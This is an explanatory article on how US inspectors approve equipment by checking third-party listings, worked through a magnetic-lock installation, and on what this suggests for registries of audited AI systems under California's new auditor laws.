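# Checking a Listing Instead of Re-testing: Building and Fire Inspection as a Model for Registries of Audited AI Systems

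## Why inspectors check listings instead of testing products

In the United States, building and fire inspectors decide whether equipment may go into service, often without testing it themselves. Instead, they check that an independent organisation has tested the product and published the result, called a listing, and that the installer has followed its terms. A fire alarm control panel shows why they work this way.

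An inspector accepting a new fire alarm system can test much of it on site. The *Fire alarm acceptance testing checklist* from the fire marshal's office at UC Davis Health, a Californian hospital system, requires a contractor to stand by to test the air-duct detectors with aerosol smoke. It also requires a printout showing that the panel, the cabinet of electronics that receives signals from the smoke detectors and sounds the alarm, has run on battery for 24 hours. A similar checklist from the North Carolina Department of Administration has the installer give advance notice of a full system test so that the inspector can choose to attend.

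All this shows that the alarm works on the day, but not that the panel meets its product standard, UL 864. The 2003 edition of that standard added roughly 300 requirements, nearly doubling its size, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Fire Alarm 411*, and the standard has since reached its 11th edition. Testing a panel against all of it during a site inspection is impractical, so the inspector relies on a listing. The fire alarm code, NFPA 72, published by the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), a standards body, requires one. Section 10.3.1 of the 2025 edition, quoted in Moore (2025), *Fire Safety Q&A*, says equipment must be "listed for the purpose for which it is used."

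A hospital considering an AI program to read scans, or a grid authority considering one to balance load, is in roughly the same position as an inspector. Its staff can watch the program run, but in most cases they cannot repeat a full evaluation of it. They might instead look the system up in a registry of audited AI systems and check that the entry covers their intended use. Whether they could rely on that entry depends on what makes a listing reliable.

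### What "approved", "listed" and "labeled" mean

The definitions come from Article 100 of the National Electrical Code (NEC), which NFPA also publishes. The NEC is a model code, so it has no legal force until a state, county or city adopts it. *Is Self-Certification Good Enough?* (Earley, 2020) gives the wording of the definitions and comments on it. Earley was secretary of the code's committee for 30 years.

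"Approved" means acceptable to the authority having jurisdiction. The definition contains no technical test because its purpose is to assign the decision to someone. The authority having jurisdiction is the organisation, office or individual responsible for enforcing a code or for approving equipment, materials, an installation or a procedure. It is usually a public official such as an electrical inspector or a fire marshal, and Moore's extract from NFPA 72 also mentions health departments. EC&M's *Understanding General Requirements of the NEC, Part 3* (2025) notes that an insurer's inspection department or a property owner's agent can also fill the role, and that in a factory the state's inspector and the plant engineer often share it. A hospital deciding what equipment its own wards may use would fit this description fairly well.

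"Listed" has more conditions. The equipment must appear in a list published by an organisation that evaluates products, is acceptable to the authority, and periodically inspects production of the listed equipment. The listing must also state either that the equipment meets appropriate designated standards or that the organisation tested it and found it "suitable for a specified purpose." A list of names alone would therefore not meet the definition, nor would a single test report.

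"Labeled" means that the equipment bears the mark of such an organisation, and that the manufacturer indicates compliance by applying it. Earley concedes that this is nearly the same as "listed". In practice, the listing is in the certifier's directory, while the mark is on the product, where the inspector can see it. Both terms remain in the 2026 edition of the code. According to Codebookcity's *National Electrical Code Top Ten Tips*, most authorities will not treat an item as listed unless it also bears the label.

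### From the code to the approval

Regulating a fire alarm panel takes four steps, each done by different people. The code requires the panel to be listed for its purpose. A product standard, UL 864, specifies what the panel must do and how to test it. A certifier tests samples against the standard, publishes the listing and keeps visiting the factory. The inspector then looks up the product (the next section describes how), compares the installation with the terms of the listing, and approves or refuses it. Other products go through the same steps under different standards. The North Carolina Department of Administration's *North Carolina Requirements for Third Party Listing* (2016) gives UL 67 for panelboards, UL 651 for PVC conduit and UL 489 for moulded-case circuit breakers.

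Under this arrangement, the inspector does not need to know how to run a UL 864 test, and the laboratory never sees the building. Section 110.3(B) of the NEC connects their work by requiring installers to follow the instructions that come with a listed product. The 2026 edition adds that the manufacturer's instructions must themselves comply with the code, so they can be stricter than the code but not more lenient. EC&M's *Top 25 Changes to the 2026 National Electrical Code* lists this change first.

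A sound product with a genuine listing can still be unacceptable if the listing is for a different use. North Carolina Office of the State Fire Marshal's *Burglar Alarm Panels and Smoke Detectors* (2018) explains that a business could not add smoke detectors to a burglar alarm panel listed for residential service. Certifiers list residential panels under UL 985, and a business needs a panel listed under UL 864. This applied even to businesses that were not required to install a fire alarm, because the office did not want equipment giving a "false appearance of something it is not."

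The inspector therefore still has to decide whether to approve a product. Johnston (2021), who spent years on the NEC's committees, writes in *Product Certification (Listing)* that inspectors generally take the certification mark as a basis for approval, "but not always", and that how a product is installed and used is key to its eligibility.

### Insurers and the first laboratory

The practice began with insurers, who stood to lose money in a fire. In 1892 the insurers of the World's Columbian Exposition in Chicago considered refusing cover because the organisers were running miles of untried electrical wiring through buildings faced with plaster and jute. The insurers' associations sent for William Henry Merrill, a young electrical engineer who inspected for their counterparts in Boston. Merrill had tried to persuade the Boston insurers to test electrical equipment before it reached the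 public, but they had refused. The Exposition's insurers wrote the policies, at least partly because of Merrill's inspections. This account comes from Underwriters Laboratories' *Engineering Progress* (2016), an authorised and rather admiring company history.

According to UL Research Institutes' *Our History*, Merrill opened a laboratory above a fire patrol station with money from two regional insurers' organisations and $350 worth of equipment, and ran its first test on March 24, 1894. The product was an asbestos paper that its maker claimed was fireproof and non-absorbent. Merrill found that it was fireproof but absorbent. The laboratory incorporated in 1901 as Underwriters' Laboratories (UL), chartered to test appliances and to contract with their makers about recommending them to insurance organisations. The first people to rely on a listing were therefore insurers deciding what to cover.

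Two later changes gave the system its present form, and the first was the label. UL began certifying individual products in 1906, and by 1914 Merrill was telling NFPA's annual meeting that "a laboratory test of a sample ware is, of itself, insufficient" (reprinted in Schulte 2012, *Fire Protection History-Part 91*). By then UL inspectors were examining output at about 1,000 factories. The laboratory had issued some 40 million labels in the previous year and did 60 per cent of its work away from its own plant. Merrill was promoting a service, but his reasoning still holds, because a test of one panel is evidence about later panels only if someone checks that the factory is still making the same panel.

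The other change came in 1917, when UL separated its finances from those of the National Board of Fire Underwriters, the insurers' body that had funded it, and began to rely on fees from manufacturers. Manufacturers paid whether or not their products passed, and in those years about half did. *Engineering Progress* presents the move as a gain in independence. It did make UL independent of the insurers, but UL's income now came from the companies whose products it judged.

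In 1914, UL, NFPA and the insurers' board agreed to divide their work. UL alone would judge whether devices were suitable, and all three would continue to prepare the installation rules together. As a result, over the following decades NFPA took UL's test data and conclusions into its codes and standards, and governments made those codes law. In its current form, North Carolina's 1933 statute on electrical goods requires a qualified testing laboratory to evaluate all electrical materials, devices, appliances and equipment for safety and suitability for their intended use.

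### One evaluation for thousands of inspectors

Section 90.7 of the NEC states the economic reason for checking listings. Published results from a properly equipped laboratory avoid "repetition of examinations by different examiners, frequently with inadequate facilities for such work." They also avoid the confusion that would follow if those examiners reached conflicting conclusions, for example if one county passed a circuit breaker that the next had failed. Under the section, if a qualified laboratory has listed a piece of equipment, the inspector need not examine its factory-installed wiring except to look for alterations or damage.

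There are too few inspectors to test every product. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency, has about 2,100 inspectors for 130 million workers, according to EC&M's *Electrical Product Listing*, so most inspections fall to states, cities and plant owners. Funding laboratories would not entirely solve the problem. Earley observes that a certifier tests representative samples and may damage or destroy some of them. An inspector on site usually has only one unit, and the owner wants it back in working order.

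The same limitation applies when equipment has no listing. The authority may examine the equipment itself or require a field evaluation, in which a specialist body assesses that particular installation and attaches a field label if satisfied. This is a reasonable route for custom-built machinery, but it is less thorough than listing because the evaluators are unlikely to run destructive tests on a single machine, and the label doesn't imply any later factory visits.

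### How much the rule varies

The NEC does not require all electrical equipment to be listed, though people in the trade often believe it does. Section 110.2 requires equipment to be approved, and only particular rules require a listing. OSHA's workplace rules don't always require a listing either. The definition of "acceptable" in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions applicable to this subpart* (2017) begins with equipment that a nationally recognised testing laboratory has accepted, certified, listed or labelled. EC&M's article on listing explains two other ways for equipment to qualify. If no recognised laboratory handles a kind of equipment, inspection by another competent public authority can suffice. For custom-made equipment, the manufacturer may determine from test data that it is safe, and the employer keeps the data for OSHA to see.

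Chicago removes most of that discretion. Its amended version of Article 100, published as *14E-1-100 Definitions*, redefines "approved". Equipment, devices and appliances covered by the city's electrical code can be approved only if an approved laboratory has tested them and they bear that laboratory's label. Any laboratory that OSHA currently recognises qualifies. The definition ends: "Self-certification of equipment or installations shall not be acceptable." The commissioner of buildings is still the authority having jurisdiction, but cannot accept an unlabelled product based on its maker's test data.

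Practices differ in other cities. New York City's *COA approved fire alarm control panel* list shows the panels that the city itself has accepted, with a number and date for each. Hagerstown, Maryland, tells applicants in *Third-party certification of electrical equipment* that federal regulations require a recognised laboratory's mark on workplace equipment. This overstates the OSHA rule because it leaves out the rule's second and third routes.

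In practice, these stricter rules are often aimed at the CE mark, which manufacturers put on goods for the European market. In most cases the mark rests on self-declaration, the manufacturer's own statement that the product complies. In 2008 the European Union petitioned OSHA to accept a similar system. Earley reports that OSHA declined after studying how two European countries ran theirs, partly because it estimated that the market surveillance needed to protect American workers would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Self-declaration saves the manufacturer a certifier's fee, but the public has to pay for any effort to catch false declarations.

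### What an AI audit examines

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI models or systems, or of the organisations operating them. An audit is more formal. A qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that its information is accurate or that it meets a standard. Either may cover a model (the trained component that produces the outputs), a product built on the model (including its filters, data feeds and screens), or the company behind them. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) shows why examining one of these cannot replace examining another. Auditors who examine a product's safeguards can find out whether the company would detect and contain a jailbreak, a prompt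 written to get round the model's restrictions, but not how often jailbreaks succeed. Auditors who examine governance can establish who can halt a release, which is not enough to show that the technology is safe. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) similarly distinguishes narrow audits of a system from broad audits of the organisation's governance. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) adds the people who use the product, since a sound recommendation does little good if staff misread it or trust every output.

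Hagerstown's electrical inspection guidance warns that an assembly of listed components is not itself listed. It adds that major faults are not uncommon in equipment built entirely from approved parts, because a component that suits laboratory equipment may not suit medical equipment. By the same reasoning, if a hospital finds an audited language model in a registry, the listing does not cover a triage program that a vendor built on that model.

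Brundage and colleagues argue, much as section 90.7 does for wiring, that shared independent assessments would spare businesses and government agencies from trying to evaluate the most advanced AI systems on their own. Their proposal covers companies that develop those systems but not those that only deploy them. They write that an audit of a downstream company would be fully credible only if the underlying model or system had also been audited, and that high-risk settings would still need their own assessments.

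## Checking a listing on site

An electromagnetic door lock shows how an inspector checks a listing and why a listed product can still fail. The lock is a magnet on the door frame that holds a steel plate on the door while the power is on. Most locks let people out when they turn the handle, but a magnetic lock usually needs a separate release device, such as a motion sensor or a switch, as iDigHardware's *Electromagnetic Locks* (2019) explains. Staff of Allegion, a lock maker, run iDigHardware, a website about code requirements for doors.

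Suppose that an office has fitted a Schlage M490, one of Allegion's magnetic locks, to its lobby door. When someone inside walks towards the door, a sensor cuts the power and the door opens freely. An inspector deciding whether to accept the lock would take these steps:

1. Find the certification mark.
2. Identify the certifier, the model and the product category.
3. Look the model up in the certifier's directory.
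4. Read the category's guide information for the standard and any limits.
5. Compare the listed use with the actual use.
6. Check the installation against the manufacturer's instructions.
7. Approve, refuse or ask for more evidence.

### From the mark to the directory

On access control equipment, UL's current mark consists of the UL symbol, the words "CERTIFIED", "SAFETY" and "SECURITY", a country code and a file number. Inspectors can use the file number to find the directory entry, according to IAEI Magazine's *UL's New Enhanced Certification Mark*. UL allows manufacturers to put the mark on the smallest box that holds the product, so an inspector who finds no mark on the lock may have to ask the installer for the packaging.

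UL also has a Recognized Component Mark for parts that are incomplete or limited in performance. In the 2015 introduction to its directory, UL warned that this mark is not evidence of listing. If the code requires a listed lock, a lock with only the component mark doesn't qualify.

The certifier can be a laboratory other than UL. Intertek, a competitor, certifies locks to the same standards under its ETL mark and has its own directory. iDigHardware's *Q&A from Live With Lori Session 1* (2026) calls it a common misconception that only UL can test to UL standards.

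UL's directory is called Product iQ, and anyone can use it free after registering. UL Solutions' *Product Sourcing and Certifications Database* explains that users can search by keyword, file number or category code, among other things. UL Solutions is the company that now runs UL's certification business. The category codes have four letters, and they matter because several categories cover magnetic locks or the systems that use them. Chavez, in *Locking Configurations for Access and Egress Control*, sets out the main ones for UL:

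| Category | Standard | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| ALVY | UL 294 | Access control system units |
| FWAX | UL 294 | Special locking arrangements, such as locks that delay exit |
| CVYT | UL 1034 | Burglary-resistant electromagnetic locks |
| GWXT | UL 10C | Electromagnetic locks for fire doors |

iDigHardware describes searching Product iQ for the M490. Entering the model number brings up several listings, and the top one has "ALVY" in its name, so it is the UL 294 listing. Opening it shows the other locks in the series that share the listing, with a link to more about the category.

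The instructions packed with a product are less useful than the online directory. Schlage's *M400 Series Installation Instructions*, printed in 2015, give UL 1034 and UL 10C for the M490 but do not mention UL 294. An inspector who needed a UL 294 listing and read only the instructions could have refused a lock that Product iQ shows as having one. iDigHardware recommends the live directories because printed specifications go out of date, while a suspended or modified listing shows up online immediately. That may be optimistic, since in 2022 entries such as UL's *Lampholders, Medium Base* carried a notice that users might find duplicate, missing or outdated data and should contact customer service.

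How often inspectors look products up is uncertain. iDigHardware says they often check the directories on their phones or tablets during a walkthrough and may reject a product that isn't listed. It cites no survey or audit, so this is a lock maker's impression. Some inspectors probably rely on documents the installer gives them. SDC's *UL Listed Products*, a page from another lock maker, offers listings to download for that purpose. A printed listing shows the entry only as it was on the day of printing.

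### Why the inspector needs both

According to UL's 2015 introduction, a model number in the directory means that samples of the product passed, and that the manufacturer may put the mark on units that continue to comply. Manufacturers don't have to mark everything they make, and unmarked units don't have to meet UL's requirements. Two locks with the same model number could therefore match the same entry even if only one was made under UL's continuing checks on production, which it calls surveillance.

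UL's *Confirmation Letter* (2021), written for Paxton, a British maker of access control equipment, states that a product's appearance in Product iQ "does not in itself mean" that it is subject to surveillance. Only units with the authorised mark, company name and product designation count as covered. A certificate doesn't show that a unit is covered either. UL's *Certificate of Compliance* (2026), issued to the firestopping manufacturer RectorSeal, states that it gives no authority to apply the mark.

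The mark alone is not enough because it has no room to state the listing's limits, and a counterfeiter can copy it. The inspector uses the mark to match the unit on the door to its listing, and the directory to see what the listing covers. A hospital using an AI registry would need some equivalent of the mark, because an entry might name a triage program without showing that the copy on the hospital's servers is the version the auditors examined.

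### Reading the entry

The guide information for ALVY, the category for equipment that controls entry to an area or access to a device, lists UL 294 as the basic standard. The guide says UL investigates access control systems "as a complete configuration", using the components that the manufacturer specifies, so a different power supply might take the installation outside what UL tested. Paxton's entry gives the make and model of the power injector that UL used to test some of the controllers.

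Entries can contain other conditions that an inspector would miss by checking only the model number. UL's *Access Control System Units* (2020), the entry for the lock maker dormakaba, lists a power controller that reaches its standby rating only with batteries of a stated capacity. It also lists a wireless gateway marked "Supplemental use only".

UL 294 also has four performance levels, assigned separately for encryption, resistance to attack, endurance and standby power. iDigHardware explains that Level I requires no encryption, attack test or backup battery, and only 1,000 cycles of operation. Level IV requires 256-bit encryption, survival of a five-minute attack, 100,000 cycles and four hours on battery. A reader for a supply cupboard and one for a server room could both truthfully be called listed to UL 294, so an inspector who needs to know the difference has to read the levels in the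 entry.

Some products have no published standard. UL's introduction says that UL then develops requirements from other sources and its own judgement. The listing is still genuine, but the inspector has no public standard to read alongside it.

### Comparing the listing with the door

Whether the lobby door needs a listed lock depends on the building code and its edition. iDigHardware's *Decoded Listings for Electrified Hardware* (2025) traces how the requirement changed in the International Building Code (IBC), a model code that many American jurisdictions adopt. From 2012, the IBC required a UL 294 listing for certain "special locking arrangements", which can affect how people get out. The requirement covered system "units", but it was unclear whether these included power supplies and switches. The 2024 edition accepts either UL 294 or UL 1034 and applies the requirement only to the locking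 device. Under the model codes, an electrified lock that always opens from the inside with its ordinary handle needs neither listing.

The M490 on the lobby door passes under either wording, because the directory lists it under UL 294 and the manufacturer also cites UL 1034. Approval has been harder for other products. iDigHardware's *UL 294 Follow-Up* (2017) reports that some authorities did not realise a listing was required, while others wanted one for every component with a wire. In the comments, an installer near Washington, DC, described an authority that demanded UL 294 listings for relays, motion detectors and door contacts, and would not let existing unlisted parts stay. The installer could find almost no listed door contacts to buy.

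Insisting on the wrong standard can also lead to a weaker product. According to iDigHardware, some authorities require UL 294 for electric strikes, the powered plates that release a door latch, and refuse UL 1034. But UL 1034 requires at least 100,000 cycles of operation, a hundred times the UL 294 minimum, and has tougher strength tests. Allegion sells these products and benefits from wider acceptance, but the 2024 codes support its position.

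The inspector also needs to know how the door is supposed to work. The City of Austin's *Electrical Locking System Guideline* (2024) requires applicants to state in their plans, for each electrically locked door, the type of locking and what happens when the fire alarm sounds, the sprinklers activate or the power fails.

Austin's fire inspectors check eight items on a sensor-released door, one of which is the lock's UL listing. The sensor must unlock the door as someone approaches. The door must also unlock if the sensor or the lock loses power, or if someone presses the push-to-exit button. The fire alarm and the sprinklers must each unlock it and keep it unlocked until someone resets them, and there must be emergency lighting on the side people leave from. An inspector can check all of this at the door in a few minutes, while the listing covers the lock's construction and performance.

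### Checking the instructions

Section 110.3(B) of the NEC makes the M490's instructions binding. In them, Schlage limits the M490 to indoor use and requires connection to UL-listed equipment. The installer must fit all four fixing screws in the mounting bracket and, on most doors, tighten the steel plate's bolt to at least 120 inch-pounds. The supplied fastener for hollow doors suits only doors 45 mm thick, and Schlage warns that the wrong fastener could cause injury.

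Some of these points are easy to check. The inspector can see that the lobby is indoors and measure the door, but is unlikely to test the bolt with a torque wrench. Other locks have different limits. Schlage's *M390RFK Installation Instructions* allow that lock only on fire doors no more than 4 feet wide and 8 feet high, if it is used on a fire door at all. They also require installation to follow NFPA's Life Safety Code and the local authority's requirements, so the installer must also satisfy the inspector.

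If the lobby door meets these conditions and passes the tests on site, the inspector can approve it.

### The same lock on the wrong door

Now suppose the office moves the M490 to a rear exit with a panic bar, a horizontal bar that unlatches the door when pushed. The installer wires the magnet so that only a card reader or the fire alarm releases it. The lock has the same mark and model number, and Product iQ gives the same result. But if someone needs to get out before the alarm sounds, pushing the bar won't open the door, because the magnet holds it shut with up to 1,500 pounds of force.

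Schlage's instructions say that the lock must not impair panic hardware or the intended operation of an emergency exit. The installation therefore violates section 110.3(B), and almost certainly the building code as well. iDigHardware says its staff constantly encounter people who believe a door may lock people in as long as the fire alarm releases it. It says the codes allow this only in certain health care units where patients need containment, on stairwell doors that people use to re-enter a floor, and in some elevator lobbies.

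The inspector should refuse this installation, although the lock may be good. The office could install a switch in the panic bar that cuts power to the magnet directly. Austin accepts that arrangement in most buildings if the door meets the city's other conditions, such as unlocking when the power fails. Installing the M490 on an outdoor gate would be an easier mistake to spot, because the instructions restrict it to indoor use.

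If the directory entry doesn't make clear whether a listing covers an unusual use, the inspector can ask the certifier and withhold approval until the answer arrives. UL's *Certifications*, a page for code authorities, gives a phone number and email address for staff who answer questions about which uses UL has certified a product for.

### What the inspector can leave to the laboratory

Under section 90.7, an inspector checks a magnetic lock's factory-made parts only for alterations or damage, which saves a good deal of work. The UL 1034 tests that iDigHardware describes include a steady pull of up to 1,500 pounds for one minute and five blows from a 100-pound steel ram. The laboratory then repeats the strength tests with the lock at 85 per cent of its rated voltage.

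North Carolina's official interpretation, given in the NC Office of the State Fire Marshal's *Qualified Testing Laboratories* (2023), goes further. It concludes that listing and labelling satisfy both section 90.7 and section 110.3(A), which sets out what to consider when examining equipment, and that the NEC cannot require any further examination of listed and labelled equipment. State law deems labelled equipment to meet the building code "without further inspection". Johnston's *Getting the Green Light* (2026) describes a larger role for inspectors, who use the factors in section 110.3(A), including mechanical strength, insulation, heating effects and space for bending wires, when they decide what to approve.

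Even searching for alterations takes some judgement. Schlage's instructions allow the installer to remove the M490's wiring cover and turn the magnet around to suit the door. On some versions, the installer also drills a hole for an indicator light. Signs that someone has opened the housing therefore do not prove tampering, so the inspector has to compare the installed unit with the instructions.

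The inspector is still responsible for interpreting the code, approving the equipment and judging how the installer has used it. North Carolina also expects inspectors to notify the laboratory if they see listed equipment that has caused a fire or a shock, equipment that doesn't comply with its listing, or labels that are misused or counterfeit. Where necessary, they should also file a product incident report. Inspectors can't repeat the laboratory's tests, but they see how products behave in real buildings, which the laboratory may not.

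### Whether listings expire

Unlike many licences, UL listings generally don't expire after a fixed period, so an old date in the directory isn't evidence that a listing has lapsed. A March 2022 printout of dormakaba's entry showed a "last updated" date of July 2020 and no end date. It listed products certified under the sixth edition of UL 294 alongside others certified under the seventh. RectorSeal's certificate, issued on 31 March 2026, refers to a report from February 1992 and also has no expiry date.

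UL Solutions' *Follow-Up Service Terms* (2024) set out the continuing contract between UL and the manufacturer under which a product stays eligible for the mark. Deadlines mostly come from changes in the standard. According to UL Solutions' *Certification Requirement Change FAQs*, UL announces the new requirements, the date they take effect, and the deadline for submitting products for re-evaluation. It then reviews each manufacturer's file and writes to say whether the product needs re-evaluation.

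The effect of a new edition on existing products varies, even within one standard. Intertek's *Standards Update Notice* (2024) covers the eighth edition of UL 294, which took effect on 24 May 2025. Products that Intertek had already certified needed no action unless a later modification required evaluation or testing. For the seventh edition, which took effect in June 2020, Intertek had required a review of all existing listing reports. An access control unit with a valid listing may therefore have passed an older edition. UL's entries for dormakaba and Paxton give the edition, as does UL's *Certificate of Compliance* (2025) for Camden Door Controls, which lists the eighth.

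The ICC Evaluation Service, which belongs to the same group as the publisher of the IBC, issues reports on whether building products meet the code's requirements. These are often new kinds of products that the code does not specifically cover. Each report has a date on which it is subject to renewal, usually a year or two after issue. An inspector with a copy can check whether that date has passed, but only the online version will show whether the service has revised or cancelled the report early.

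A renewal date offers some protection against a product being forgotten, because the report comes up for review by default. An undated listing stays the same until the certifier or the manufacturer acts. This avoids pointless renewals for a product that hasn't changed in 20 years, but the inspector must then depend on the certifier's surveillance and an up-to-date directory. For UL products, the inspector can also ask UL Solutions' customer service whether a certification is still valid.

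### Unlisted and altered equipment

Some equipment has no listing, and some is no longer covered by its listing because an installer has altered it. For example, a contractor might build a one-off control panel for the office's doors, or cut into the M490's housing to fit an awkward frame. In either case, the inspector can ask for a field evaluation, grant special permission or reject the equipment.

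NFPA 790 sets out the competence expected of organisations that carry out field evaluations, and NFPA 791 recommends procedures for evaluating unlabelled electrical equipment. The evaluating organisation is often also an OSHA-recognised laboratory, but EC&M notes that it doesn't have to be. The inspector should also read the report that accompanies the field label, since it describes the requirements the equipment met.

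Johnston says these evaluations typically apply only to the facility and location where they take place, so a label on this office's control panel would not cover an identical panel across town. Manufacturers, owners, contractors and authorities can all request an evaluation, according to UL Solutions' *UL Fire Rated Doors Guide*, which describes the service as a way to help the authority decide.

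A field label may not be enough where the code specifically requires "listed" equipment, as the IBC does for the lock on the lobby door. According to EC&M, equipment with a field label is probably still not listed, although authorities typically accept it. An inspector who accepts it is using discretion, and it would be sensible to record the reasons.

Special permission is for installations, equipment or methods that the current code does not address. Johnston writes that authorities seldom grant it and must do so in writing. It might suit a new type of lock that no standard yet covers, but it would be a poor way to excuse an ordinary product whose manufacturer had not paid for certification. If the owner will not pay for an evaluation and the authority sees no grounds for special permission, the inspector should refuse the equipment. Neither an evaluation nor special permission would help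 with the M490 on the rear exit, which is already listed and needs different wiring.

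## Deciding whose certificates count

The mark on a door lock and the matching directory entry are reliable only if the organisation that issued them is competent and honest. Anyone can design a mark and put a directory online, so the authority having jurisdiction must decide which certifiers to accept. Few building departments could assess a testing laboratory, so many, including Chicago's, rely on OSHA to do it.

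### How OSHA recognises a laboratory

OSHA calls these organisations Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratories. The programme supports OSHA's own workplace rules. Its legal basis is section 1910.7 of Title 29 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which the eCFR publishes as *Definition and requirements for a nationally recognized testing laboratory*.

A laboratory must be competent in each kind of equipment it lists. OSHA requires suitable test equipment and facilities, trained staff, written procedures, and programmes for calibration and quality control. The laboratory must also control the use of its mark, which includes inspecting factory production and checking marked products in the field. It must be completely independent of the manufacturers and vendors whose products it tests, and of the employers who use those products. It also needs procedures for reporting without bias and handling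 complaints fairly.

OSHA (2000) explained in its guidelines for applicants that a laboratory must be able to certify products as well as test them. A laboratory that had excellent instruments but did not inspect factories would not qualify. An organisation that evaluated an AI model once, published a report and had no further contact with the developer would not qualify either.

Independence in this programme concerns ownership and control, and laboratories may still charge manufacturers for testing. Independence can be difficult to judge. OSHA at first moved to deny one laboratory's renewal over its independence, then granted the renewal. OSHA's notice of the final decision, *Curtis-Straus LLC*, describes recognition as an acknowledgement that the laboratory can independently test and certify the specific products within its scope.

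That scope is a list of test standards. OSHA may recognise a laboratory for panelboards but not for access control equipment, even though the laboratory puts the same mark on both. An inspector who finds an unfamiliar mark on a magnetic lock should therefore check whether OSHA recognises the laboratory specifically for UL 294, the access control standard.

OSHA also changes the list of standards. Lab Manager, a trade magazine, describes OSHA's removal of 16 test standards from the programme. Some laboratories that test electrical equipment for hazardous locations may have to move from ISA 12.12.01 to UL 121201, which could mean rewriting their procedures and report templates. A registry of AI auditors could not copy this arrangement until there were standards to list.

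OSHA's *Appendix A to §1910.7* (2025) sets out how laboratories gain recognition, renew it, extend it to more standards and lose it. Recognition lasts five years, during which OSHA audits the laboratories. An older OSHA directive provided for on-site, office and unscheduled audits.

The laboratories pay for these audits. Under a fee schedule archived in 2004, OSHA billed each laboratory for the actual cost, including the auditors' travel at government rates. If a laboratory ignored the bill and then a late notice, OSHA would begin revoking its recognition. Although the laboratory paid its auditor, it could not negotiate the fee or choose a more lenient agency.

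In February 2008, OSHA announced that it had revoked its recognition of Applied Research Laboratories, as ISHN's *OSHA revokes ARL's status as a Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratory* (2008) reported. An inspector using an old list of acceptable laboratories could have kept accepting the laboratory's mark, so inspectors need to check the list of certifiers online for the same reason they check the listing itself.

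### What happens after the test

OSHA requires factory inspections for the reason Merrill gave in 1914, that testing one sample is not enough. When a certifier lists a product, it also writes a description of the certified design, including its components, materials and ratings. The certifier's field representative later visits the factory, often unannounced, picks units from the production line and compares them with the description. This costs much less than repeating the tests, and it will reveal whether the manufacturer has switched to a cheaper relay or a thinner housing.

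If a unit doesn't match, the representative reports the difference. The manufacturer must then correct the product, remove the mark, or hold the goods until the certifier has evaluated the change. A manufacturer that persists can lose the right to use the mark. The certifier also learns about problems from inspectors' reports.

For AI, the closest equivalent of a factory visit would be checking that the developer is still running the version the auditors examined. In some ways this should be easier than visiting factories, because software can compare two files exactly and do so every day. But a developer may change an AI product weekly, while a circuit breaker can stay the same for years. A certifier could not keep up if it had to re-evaluate every change, but if it ignored changes, its certificate would soon cover a version that was no longer in use.

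### California's registry of AI auditors

No American authority yet recognizes AI evaluators the way OSHA recognizes testing laboratories. California has come closest, with two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. The laws concern AI auditors and do not create a list of AI systems that have passed an audit.

The first law, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires California's Government Operations Agency to set up a public AI Auditor Registry on its website by 1 January 2029 and give each registered auditor a number. From that date nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. The term means an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system or model needs to comply with state law.

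This definition is fairly narrow. If a hospital hired a firm to measure how often a program misses fractures, and compliance with state law did not depend on the result, the work would probably fall outside the definition. The firm would not need to register, and the hospital could not count on finding it in the registry.

A registered auditor must supply:

- its business name and contact details;
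- the California laws under which it conducts audits;
- any relevant certifications or accreditations;
- a description of its services, in no more than 500 words;
- a standard operating procedure, naming the standards it applies and its basis for any claim that its methods are accurate, reliable or valid.

The auditor may redact trade secrets from the procedure and must update its entry within 90 days of a material change. The agency publishes the information with a prominent statement that registration is not a state endorsement.

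The statute does not require the agency to examine an auditor's competence before registering it. Auditors must assign people with the necessary knowledge and skills, but the agency would enforce this duty afterwards, if someone complained. OSHA, by contrast, assesses a laboratory before recognising it. The agency may adopt regulations and further professional standards, so the registry could become more demanding than the statute. Under the statute as enacted, a hospital that checked the registry would learn that an auditor had filed its details and accepted certain duties.

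Those duties are more useful than the registration itself. An auditor may not audit its own work or a company with which it has a relationship that could reasonably be expected to impair its independence. It may not assign anyone to an audit who worked for the company on the subject of that audit in the previous 12 months. Individual auditors may not seek or accept a job with the company while taking part in the audit. An earlier version of the bill would have barred them from accepting one for 12 months afterwards, a much stronger rule. The final text also allows licensed accountants to meet the independence requirements by following their profession's standards.

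The audit report must state the scope, the results and the basis for them. It must also describe the audit's limitations, including anything within the scope that the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in access. A hospital would want to read the limitations first. But the auditor gives the report to the company, and the law doesn't require either of them to publish it or send it to the registry, so the hospital would have to ask the vendor for a copy.

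Anyone can report misconduct through the agency's website, and auditors may not retaliate against employees who do. The agency may investigate, remove an auditor from the registry after giving it notice and a chance to correct the problem, and refer the case to the Attorney General. Unlike OSHA, it has no express statutory duty to audit registered auditors routinely.

### What SB 813 adds

California's second law, SB 813, requires the same agency to develop criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating some auditors as independent verification organisations (IVOs). Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of an AI system, employs people with enough technical expertise, manages conflicts of interest and is independent of the companies it assesses. Applicants must also describe the benchmarks, metrics and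 methods they propose to use. This process is much closer to OSHA's assessment of a laboratory than registration under AB 1405 is.

The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. Grounds to consider include misrepresentation, conflicts of interest, poor record-keeping and lapses in cybersecurity. Each IVO must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and any funding changes that affect its independence.

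SB 813 does not require any company to hire an IVO or undergo an audit, and it states that it is not a recommendation or endorsement of any AI system by the state. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the law's author, calls the framework voluntary. The agency must publish its criteria, but the text does not expressly require it to publish the names of the IVOs it designates or the systems they have assessed. An authority might reasonably expect the agency to publish the IVOs' names anyway.

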